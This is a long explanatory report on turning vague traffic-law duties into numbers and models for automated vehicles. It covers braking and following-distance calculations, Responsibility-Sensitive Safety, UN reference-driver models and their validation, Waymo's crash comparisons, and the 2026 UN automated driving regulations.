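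Salem and colleagues stop at the required behaviour and don't give figures for the car's equipment. An engineer could continue the chain with a simple calculation. If *v* is the car's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, *a* its deceleration and *m* the gap it should leave, it must detect the pedestrian's intention from at least this far away:

*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* + *m*

Suppose the delay is 1 second, the car brakes at a fairly gentle 3 m/s², and it should stop 2 metres short of the person.

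| Approach speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Detection range needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 32.2 m | 48 m |
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 11.6 m | 22 m |

If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 25 metres away, a car doing 50 km/h would need to brake at 10.6 m/s². That is far above the 6.43 m/s² that the UN brake regulation requires, and probably more than the car's tyres could manage. At 30 km/h it would need only 2.4 m/s². With the gentle braking assumed above, "moderate speed" means at most about 33 km/h for this crossing, view and set of assumptions.

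The legal interpretation of "near" also affects how hard the car must brake. If the software starts looking for pedestrians 48 metres before the crossing, somebody who steps out 10 metres before it is only 38 metres from the car. At 50 km/h, the car must then brake at 4.4 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², an increase of almost half.

This chain is one way to bridge the semantic normative gap. An engineer can follow it from section 26 to a sensor's range, and after a collision an investigator can follow it back to find out whether the sensor, the braking figure or the interpretation of the law was at fault. Salem and colleagues expect such records to matter in product liability cases. They don't claim that the method guarantees lawful driving, and they note that German legal scholars don't generally accept the formalisation of law. They also modelled only two scenes, by hand, and it isn't yet known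 whether the method would remain manageable with thousands.

### In the car or in the design office

Developers can use formal rules in the car, to check its decisions as it drives, or during design, to decide how it should behave. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) takes the first approach. The car gives a Prolog program a description of its surroundings and its planned action, and the program checks these against the rules of the road. The junction system by Sartor and colleagues works in much the same way and can log the car's reasoning for use after an accident.

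Checking in the car has the advantage of using the actual situation. It also works well when the car crosses into another jurisdiction or a rule changes on a particular date. But the result depends on the car's perception. If the sensors mistake a pedestrian for a signpost, the program can apply the rules correctly and still wrongly conclude that the car has no duty to stop. And if every available action breaks some rule, a list of violations isn't enough to determine what the car should do.

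Some researchers address that last problem with "rulebooks", which rank the rules and measure how badly each planned movement would break them, so that the car can choose the least bad option. Salem and colleagues point out that the right ranking may depend on the situation, so somebody has to justify the ranking in advance.

McLachlan and colleagues thought in 2021 that legal reasoning in a moving car would take too much computing power for split-second decisions. They also noted that the languages best suited to expressing law aren't the ones used to run cars. The first objection now looks weaker because Jian and colleagues have since built an onboard monitor that checked compliance in real time during field tests.

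McLachlan and colleagues preferred to give the legal tools to designers. They compared the idea to Clippy, the paperclip that offered advice in Microsoft Office. A German project for smart electricity grids had proposed a similar assistant to warn engineers when a design broke data protection law. This is harder to do for a car, because suppliers design its parts separately, and two components that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. A shared Lawmap could at least show each supplier which driving duty its component serves.

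During design, lawyers have time to read court decisions and argue about what "near" means. They can also examine a chosen scene without worrying about faulty sensors. But they can only consider scenes that somebody has thought of, and Salem and colleagues' second pedestrian shows that a small change can defeat a sensible rule.

The earlier table suggests where each kind of check belongs. A car can monitor speed limits, signals and solid lines for itself, because these checks depend mostly on measurements. Words such as "safely" and "endanger" need an interpretation that lawyers and engineers can defend, and it should be settled before the car is on the road. The car can then apply that interpretation and record any situation that doesn't fit the assumptions behind it. For example, if the car keeps stopping for people chatting beside a zebra crossing, the designers will have evidence that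 standing nearby is a poor sign of an intention to cross.

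## Replacing vague words with numbers and driver models

A developer who has to settle what "safely" means before a car goes on sale will usually choose a number. Following distance is the easiest place to start. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. Because this purpose is explicit, an engineer can calculate which distances would achieve it.

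### How far is "sufficient"?

Suppose two cars are travelling in the same lane at the same speed, *v*, when the leader brakes hard and stops. The follower carries on at *v* for a reaction time *t* and then brakes to a stop as well, though less sharply. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least the follower's reaction distance plus its braking distance, minus the leader's braking distance. If the follower slows at *b* and the leader at *B*, the minimum gap is:

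*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*b* − *v*² ÷ 2*B*

The table gives the result at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and a lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s².

| Follower brakes at | Reaction distance | Follower's braking distance | Leader's braking distance | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 30 m | 75 m | 56 m | 49 m |
| 4 m/s² | 30 m | 112 m | 56 m | 86 m |

At 108 km/h, the Highway Code's two-second rule gives a gap of 60 metres. That is enough if the following driver brakes at 5.2 m/s² or more. Any new car should manage this on a dry road, since the UN brake regulation requires 6.43 m/s². But many drivers don't brake that hard straight away. A driver who followed the two-second rule but braked at 4 m/s² would need another 26 metres.

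Whether the formula gives 49 or 86 metres depends on the assumption about braking, which somebody has to supply.

UN Regulation No. 157, UNECE's rule for automated lane keeping systems, sets minimum time gaps for speeds up to 60 km/h. A car travelling at 20 km/h must stay at least 1.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and a car at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind, or 26.7 metres. Above 60 km/h, the system must keep whatever minimum distance the country's traffic rules require. If those rules require only a "sufficient" distance, the manufacturer still has no number to design to.

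### A formula for the duty of care

The best-known attempt to extend this reasoning to driving in general is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which came from Mobileye, a company that makes driving automation systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. They started from five rules that most drivers would recognise:

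1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't force your way into a gap that is too small.
3. Don't insist on having priority if another driver fails to give way.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

For the first rule, RSS uses the distance formula above but also assumes that the follower might speed up during its reaction time, because it hasn't yet detected the danger. If the follower gains 2 m/s in that second, it covers 31 metres instead of 30 and starts braking from 32 m/s. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 49 to 60 metres, which happens to match the two-second rule.

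RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap falls below this minimum. The proper response is then for the follower to limit its acceleration during the reaction time and afterwards brake at no less than the assumed rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that always does this will never hit the car in front. Before the two cars can collide, the gap must shrink to the minimum, which is by definition long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The same argument applies if the follower stops and later sets off from a safe gap.

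Researchers have since used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, to prove that cars following the RSS distance rule do not collide (*Slow Down, Move Over*, 2023). Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a method of driving.

The proof holds only if its assumptions do. Suppose the follower keeps exactly 49 metres, as in the first row of the table, but the leader brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. The leader now stops in about 6 metres less, and the follower hits it at 31 km/h. The follower could assume harder braking to guard against this, but it would then have to keep a longer gap. If it assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, it would need 105 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off and argued that regulators should set the values.

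Regulators have mostly not replaced vague words with numbers, and neither has the main industry standard. IEEE, an engineering body, published standard 2846 in 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that a developer's safety model must make about what other road users might reasonably do, such as how hard a car in front might brake. It doesn't fix the values. An amendment adds more lane-change scenarios and types of road user. A recommended practice from IEEE (2024) offers developers methods for finding suitable values themselves. Two companies' cars could therefore keep very different distances from other road users even if both companies follow the standard.

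### Building a careful driver

The distance formula covers one manoeuvre. For most emergencies, the legal standard is what a careful and competent driver would have done. A reference driver is a mathematical model of a human driver, meant to represent that standard. Engineers place the model in a simulated situation to find out whether it would crash, then place the ADS in the same situation and compare the results.

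A survey of such models, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as handling the car well in critical situations. It also warns that an overly careful model would make an automated car too cautious to make progress.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in January 2021, contains two models of a reference driver. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation. An approved system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a careful and competent driver could have avoided it in simulation, and the two models serve as guidance. Their official names are "performance model 1" and "performance model 2", but "fixed-delay model" and "anticipating model" describe them better.

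The fixed-delay model treats sideways movement by a car in the next lane as ordinary wandering until the centre of that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which it does only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

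The anticipating model predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross. If so, it compares the gap with two distances, both calculated from much the same formula as before. It treats the gap as unsafe below the shorter distance and safe above the longer one. In between, it brakes in proportion to the risk. It reacts in 0.75 seconds, treats 4 m/s² as comfortable braking and never brakes harder than 6 m/s².

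Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s. A car in the next lane, doing 20 m/s, starts to pull in 22 metres ahead, moving sideways at 1 m/s. If neither car brakes, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second.

| Time | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 m | The other car starts to move over, and the anticipating model begins its reaction time |
| 0.375 s | 18.3 m | The other car leaves its wandering zone, and the fixed-delay model begins to perceive the risk |
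| 0.75 s | 14.5 m | The anticipating model starts braking |
| 1.525 s | 6.8 m | The fixed-delay model starts braking |

The fixed-delay model needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed but has only 6.8, so it hits the back of the other car while still going 23 km/h faster. The anticipating model brakes more gently, so it needs 11 to 14 metres, depending on how hard it brakes, but it has 14.5 and avoids the collision.

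The two models therefore give different results for whether a careful and competent driver could have prevented this crash. The regulation also has a more exact rule for cut-ins. It requires the system to avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line, the time to collision is more than *u* ÷ 12 + 0.35 seconds, where *u* is the difference in speed in m/s. Here the threshold is 1.18 seconds. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, the time left is about 1.05 seconds, so this rule doesn't apply. That leaves the general duty to avoid "preventable" collisions, which an engineer could interpret using either model.

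### Testing the models against real people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found no published test of either UN model on real crashes or near-crashes, so they ran one. They used data from SHRP2, an American project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. An earlier study had extracted 685 cut-ins from the recordings and reviewed 209 of them. After excluding cases for reasons such as poor video, distracted drivers or drivers who steered instead of braking, the team had 38 near-crashes.

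The researchers reconstructed each event from the video and removed the human driver's response by holding the car's speed constant from the moment the driver began to slow down. Then they let each model take over. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

| | Fixed-delay model | Anticipating model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Compared with the human | Later in 27 | Earlier in 28 |
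| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

In the three collisions, the other car moved across quickly, as in the worked example. Humans react faster to a car that swerves towards them than to one that drifts, but the fixed-delay model uses a 1.15-second delay for both.

The human drivers had avoided all three of these collisions, though they weren't chosen for their skill. Two thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably average or slightly worse. A careful and competent driver should have braked earlier than these people, not half a second later. The method may account for part of the half-second, but it wouldn't explain the collisions. The researchers counted a human as reacting at a deceleration of only 0.2 m/s², which a driver can reach by easing off the accelerator.

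The human drivers' perfect record partly reflects how the events were chosen, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so leaving them out can't have changed much. A more serious limitation is that 38 cut-ins on fairly straight American roads provide little evidence about other kinds of emergency.

The evidence against the anticipating model is weaker. It brakes earlier than average drivers, as a careful driver should, and it didn't hit anything. Olleja and colleagues worry that it sometimes brakes for the wrong reason. In five events, it reacted more than 2 seconds before the human, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Every event in the sample turned into a cut-in, so this test couldn't measure false alarms. The team relied partly on an earlier study of ordinary motorway traffic, in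 which the model often reacted to cars that never left their lane.

If a reference driver is too slow, an automated car can pass the comparison and still crash where an ordinary person wouldn't. If it is too cautious, manufacturers must either outperform any real driver or build cars that brake for no obvious reason, which can endanger whoever is behind. The regulation slightly reduces the first problem by noting that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that the reference driver can't.

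### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built its own reference driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict). It represents a driver who is sober, awake and looking toward the conflict. This is a higher benchmark than the average motorist, who is sometimes impaired or distracted.

NIEON models how a driver responds to surprise. The driver expects other road users to behave in a certain way and revises those expectations as evidence builds up that something else is happening. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that response time increases linearly with the time this evidence takes to build up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the response time is 0.4 seconds plus half the build-up time. If a car swerves in and the evidence builds up over 0.4 seconds, the driver responds after 0.6 seconds. If a car drifts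 across and the evidence takes 2 seconds to build up, the driver responds after 1.4 seconds. The UN's fixed-delay model lacks this variation.

Waymo's engineers simulate conflicts that another road user starts, then compare how often the Waymo system and NIEON each collide and how often those collisions would injure someone. They can make the test stricter by lowering the constant in the response-time formula (0.4 in the invented example). According to the paper, this is much like choosing a different percentile of the human population. The company therefore decides whether its cars must match a typical attentive driver or an unusually quick one.

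The tests also begin at the start of the emergency. A careful driver who sees children outside a school has already slowed down, and may never need a quick reaction. NIEON measures how well a driver responds to an emergency, which leaves out much of what the law means by care. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that simulated testing in general concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects the rest of good driving. Officials now accept several ways of benchmarking an ADS, so a developer need not rely on a reference driver alone.

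### Counting crashes

A company can count how often real drivers crash instead of modelling a human driver. In 2025, Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers would have caused.

Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. These are crashes per million miles:

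| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo had 182 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate over the same mileage. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police records of crashes in each city, leaving out motorways and adjusting for the neighbourhoods where the robotaxis do most of their driving. They also raise the human injury rate, because Americans don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the 82% reduction would be roughly three quarters.

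Location matters more. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. This is the main reason Waymo can report a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. Against the Phoenix benchmark, San Francisco's reduction would be 66%.

The choice of human-driven cars for comparison matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

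Outside researchers reached a similar overall conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Because robotaxi companies report minor crashes that no motorist would report to the police, the researchers read hundreds of crash descriptions and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each crash. By that test, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

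The method is sensible, but the measurement itself relies on an open standard, because the result depends on three researchers' view of what reasonable people do. The result also varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

Injury figures are also harder to compare because robotaxis are often empty and so have no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless vehicles in reported crashes were empty. Among crashes that met a minimum severity, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. The first figure rose to 44% when the automated vehicle had a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about two fifths of the difference.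 Empty cars can't explain Waymo's results for people outside the car, such as the 93% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. But the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, while British law compares the accused with a careful and competent driver. A fleet could do much better than that average and still fall short of the legal standard.

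An average also can't show whether a car drove with care on a particular occasion, just as thirty years without a crash doesn't prove that a driver was paying attention on a particular morning. Teoh and colleagues mention a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the crash, and will presumably want to know how fast the car approached, what it could detect and whether a careful driver would have slowed down sooner. Investigators can't answer any of these questions from the fleet's record with other pedestrians.

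Even a repeated fault can barely change a large fleet's crash figures. Suppose a software error made Waymo's cars misjudge one unusual kind of junction and caused ten extra crashes with injuries, each of which might be a clear case of careless driving. The total would rise from 182 to 192, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

Fatal accidents are rare, so measuring their rate also takes many miles. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles. Showing statistically that a machine is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, and they argued that the count should restart whenever the planning software changes. Waymo has driven about 270 million miles, less than 1% of that distance.

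### Who chooses the number

All of these methods depend on decisions about how much risk or inconvenience people should accept. For example, if cars are 4.5 metres long and travel at 30 m/s, a lane with 49-metre gaps carries about 2,000 cars an hour, and a lane with 86-metre gaps carries about 1,200. The longer gap is safer but causes more congestion, and physics can't determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile. An engineer who writes 6 m/s² into a specification has therefore made a political choice, even though the figure looks like a measurement.

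RSS is supposed to separate acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates part of RSS into deontic logic, calls those notions "fundamentally social" because they depend on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly agree. They describe reasonable care as a matter of changing social norms, which is why they want regulators to choose the values. But their model includes a preference before any regulator is involved, because they require a "useful" interpretation of the law, meaning one that doesn't make cars so defensive that they block traffic and limit how widely companies can deploy them. A company that sells such systems would naturally care about that, but a pedestrian trying to cross the road might consider it less important.

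Some choices are built into the structure of the driver models rather than their numbers. Both UN models can brake but not steer, and the fixed-delay model never slows down in advance. Changing that model's reaction time would not make it slow down as a precaution near a school, as a careful driver would.

Defenders of numbers can reply that a stated number is at least open to challenge, since it can be tested in a way that "due care" can't. The UN had published the fixed-delay model's values, so Olleja and colleagues could run it through 38 near-crashes and show that it crashes where ordinary people don't. The code for the anticipating model is free to download, so it can be tested too.

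Someone has to choose a following distance even if the statute is vague, because an automated car must keep some distance from the car in front. If the law requires only a "sufficient" gap, the developer makes that choice in private, and other people may first hear about it after a crash. The choice involves a value judgement either way, and it is better to publish it.

The reply holds only if people can find out why a number was chosen and have some way to change it. The UN regulation gives no source for its figures of 0.4 and 0.75 seconds, although a Japanese industry association has published some background. IEEE sells its standard, so a cycling group would have to buy it before disputing its assumptions. Waymo has explained how it can make its test stricter, but the company decides how strict to be. Few people outside the industry could judge whether braking should build up at 12.65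 m/s³, let alone argue about it at a UN meeting.

If the required gap is a published number, a manufacturer whose cars always keep it can also claim to have done its duty, even when the gap was plainly too short for the conditions. Britain has declined to set a numerical safety target for automated driving. Germany's rule for fog offers another way to limit the problem, because its 50 km/h is only a maximum and drivers must go slower if conditions require it. A rule on following distance could likewise publish a minimum for ordinary conditions, while the general duty of care would still require a longer gap when necessary. A car that kept to a minimum of 49 metres on an icy road could then still be breaking the law.

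## How vehicle approval now includes the driver's standard

Even after a developer has defined "sufficient" distance as a number, someone must still decide whether the car as a whole drives well enough. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations, adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS). Both require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". British courts apply almost the same phrase to motorists accused of careless driving. A standard for judging drivers now appears in vehicle regulations, alongside technical requirements such as stopping distances and the colour of warning lamps.

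### Two texts under two treaties

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The UN Regulation comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members can grant type approvals and recognise one another's. The GTR comes under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries that don't use type approval, such as the United States.

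The GTR has formally existed since the day of the vote. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. But the GTR doesn't bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law. A party that decides it can't do so must tell WP.29 why in writing.

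Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the text and gave them six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It won't bind countries on that date if they have objected or given notice that they won't apply it yet.

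In June, UN News reported that the new rules would probably take effect in about a month. That can't be right for Regulation No. 185, because the objection period hadn't started by then.

### Requirements without a pass mark

To approve brakes, a technical service measures a stop and compares the result with a formula. The new texts contain much less of this kind of testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the GTR has no single performance threshold.

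The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in America, quoted three of the main requirements when it commented on the draft GTR in February:

- The ADS must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".
- Its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions".
- It "shall comply with traffic rules".

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a lawyer's summary written after the vote, covers the same subjects. The requirements use the word "shall", which is typical of a technical standard, but their content comes from driver law. The ADS must also avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic flow, much as a British driver must not drive unnecessarily slowly.

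The three requirements don't fit together perfectly, because they rest on different ideas of safety. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compared earlier approval rules in Europe and distinguished absolute safety, which means no risk at all, from relative safety, which means that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Engineers nearly always mean relative safety. They usually define risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and they assume that a complex machine will sometimes fail. Members of the public and some lawyers may take "safe" as a promise that nobody will get hurt.

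In their review, Nolte and colleagues found that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles define "unreasonable risk" but not "safety" or "risk", so readers have to infer those meanings from context. The researchers worry that a manufacturer and an authority can agree that a car must be "safe" and discover only during the approval that they meant different things.

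The draft GTR used both a relative standard, "free from unreasonable safety risks", and one that sounds absolute, "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance objected to the second because sensors get blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. It wanted the unreasonable-risk test throughout. Its position is easier to sympathise with given Nolte and colleagues' points that a developer can't foresee every situation and that a car cautious enough to remove all risk would provide little mobility.

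But the word "cause" already covers part of what the Alliance wanted. If a child runs out from behind a van and the car brakes as early and as hard as it can, it's natural to say that the car didn't cause the collision. Cases in which the software could have slowed down earlier are harder, and deciding the cause there quickly becomes a matter of what a careful driver would have done.

Even the definitions needed judgement. In May, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question, which resembles Hart's question of whether a toy car counts as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from the park.

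### What a manufacturer submits

Since no single test can settle whether an ADS meets these requirements, the manufacturer has to supply several kinds of evidence.

The manufacturer must first have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and reducing risks from design until the end of the vehicle's life. At this stage, an assessor examines the company rather than the car. For example, if a test driver reports that the car hesitated at a roundabout, the procedures should determine who investigates, who can stop a software release and who checks that the repair worked.

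The manufacturer must then test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can run thousands of dangerous encounters without hurting anyone, but its pedestrians may not behave like real ones. Track tests use a real car in a few staged situations. Road tests include events nobody thought to stage, but rarely involve serious emergencies. The manufacturer must also show that its simulator is credible. The Alliance complained that the draft covered even the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation, but did not specify how much testing would be "sufficient".

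The safety case combines this material into one argument. The authority reviews it and may run its own tests to confirm the results.

### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case can run to thousands of pages, but one branch is enough to show how it works. In the example below, a company wants approval for a robotaxi that will drive in one town, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. The test figures are invented.

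1. *Main claim:* within these conditions, the ADS is at least as safe as a careful and competent driver.
2. *Supporting claim:* it gives way to pedestrians at zebra crossings, even when a parked vehicle hides them.
3. *Argument:* a careful driver who could see a pedestrian only from 25 metres away would slow to 30 km/h. From that speed, with a one-second delay, the car can stop 2 metres short by braking at 2.4 m/s².
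4. *Simulation:* in 10,000 runs with different vans, walking speeds and light, the car hit nobody.
5. *Track:* in 50 runs with a dummy, the car stopped within half a metre of where the simulator had predicted.
6. *Road:* in 3,000 approaches to real crossings, the car slowed to 30 km/h or less whenever its view was blocked.
7. *Monitoring:* after launch, the company will review every case of hard braking near a crossing.

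The assessor can easily check the arithmetic in step 3, but the claim that a careful driver would slow to 30 km/h is harder to check because no instrument measures it. The company might support the claim with recordings of good drivers, the wording of the traffic code or a reference driver, but the assessor still has to decide whether that is convincing.

Step 4 cannot rule out a collision rate that would matter in a large fleet. If 10,000 independent runs produce no collisions, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet that encountered hidden pedestrians 100,000 times a year would hit about 30 of them. To reduce that figure to one, the company would need around 300,000 runs without a collision. Those runs would help only if the simulated encounters resembled real ones, which is why the track results matter.

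An assessor should also look for omissions. This branch doesn't cover a child on a scooter, who reaches the crossing much faster than someone on foot. The company may have dealt with scooters elsewhere in the file, or may not have thought of them. A brake test can't have this kind of omission, because the regulation lists everything the test must include.

The argument is harder to write for newer "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. An engineer may have no separate rule about slowing down for a blocked view to show an assessor. In a paper for the UN group that drafts the rules, Japan described such systems as flexible and cheaper to deploy, but noted that people can't easily see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of a crash. The group is only starting to consider whether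 these systems need their own requirements.

### Watching the fleet after approval

The manufacturer still has duties once the cars are on the road. It must promptly tell the authority about the most serious events, called critical occurrences, and send shorter-term reports on other significant events and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder.

The Alliance also objected to the draft's reporting thresholds. One was an injury that needed "medical attention", which the Alliance said might include somebody who went to a pharmacy for a bandage. Another was a vehicle that needed towing, which the Alliance criticised because a minor knock to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive.

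Both complaints about the threshold are fair, but a low one has some advantages when nobody yet knows which small incidents predict large ones. Consumer Reports (2026) wanted companies to also report how far their cars had driven with the ADS on, because ten crashes in one million miles is a much higher rate than ten in fifty million.

Monitoring can also include warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. In October, the European Commission presented tests of two possible signs to the UN group, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The tests used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American recordings that Olleja and colleagues also used. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing. This means that if one crash and one stretch of ordinary driving were ranked by this measure, the crash would be rated more dangerous about 88% of the time.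 Time to collision scored 0.832. Both measures are useful, but crashes are so rare that most of the moments flagged by either one would still be ordinary driving.

### Who is the careful and competent driver?

Unlike Regulation No. 157, the new texts don't include a mathematical model of the careful and competent driver. Countries and companies have instead been working on a guidance document, and its most important part may be how it treats this phrase.

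The United Kingdom proposed on 31 May that manufacturers should explain how they had determined and applied the concept, and that they could do so in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a later revision, which gives examples of two kinds of method. One uses a reference driver, such as Waymo's NIEON. In the other, which is "behaviour-based", the company would, roughly, describe how a careful and competent person behaves in a situation and then show that its system behaves at least as well.

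A comparison with a reference driver and a behaviour-based comparison can give different results for the same car. Suppose a robotaxi passes a school at 48 km/h as children are leaving and hits a child who runs out, although it brakes faster than any human could. The car does well against a reference driver who starts at the same speed. A behaviour-based comparison could also include the car's speed as it approached the school.

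The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a similar point about one set of draft approval rules. It welcomed the requirement that automated vehicles anticipate danger, but complained that the detailed requirements and parameters didn't explicitly include anticipation.

Under the revised wording, neither method is presumed better, and a manufacturer may combine them. The manufacturer must take account of national differences and choose any data on human drivers with care. This flexibility leaves room for better methods, but it also lets a company choose the comparison in which its car is most likely to do well. An assessor could reduce that risk by asking for both methods, at least in situations such as the school run where they are likely to give different results.

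The guidance isn't final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records the timetable that the responsible UN working party, GRVA, set in September. WP.29 was to consider the document informally at its meeting of 16–20 November, with no vote on adoption planned, and could adopt it in March 2027. On this timetable, Regulation No. 185 could enter into force about two months before its guidance is adopted.

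### One approval and many traffic codes

One country's approval of a car's brakes can easily serve another, because brakes work the same way on both sides of a border. Traffic rules, however, differ between countries. German drivers must leave at least 2 metres when they overtake a cyclist outside a built-up area, a distance that another country may not require. A car from France has to drive on the other side of the road in Britain.

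The UN texts refer to local traffic law instead of harmonising it. The ADS must comply with traffic rules under the "relevant law within the area of operation". A French authority approving a car for use in France and Germany would therefore have to judge whether the car obeys German traffic law as well as French.

That gives the first authority a lot of responsibility. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to those that only receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country may therefore know its own traffic rules well but have nobody who can assess a safety case.

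One proposed solution is an amendment to Regulation No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would have to summarize, for each territory where the lane keeping system could be active, its definition of safety, the level of driver it used for comparison, its assessment of the traffic rules and its tests. The approving authority would notify the other countries at least 30 days before granting approval, so that they could review the material and, if necessary, start a dispute. The industry bodies OICA and CLEPA opposed compulsory advance notice but were willing to share a list of the territories during the approval process. In September, GRVA adopted amendments on the use of these systems in several territories.

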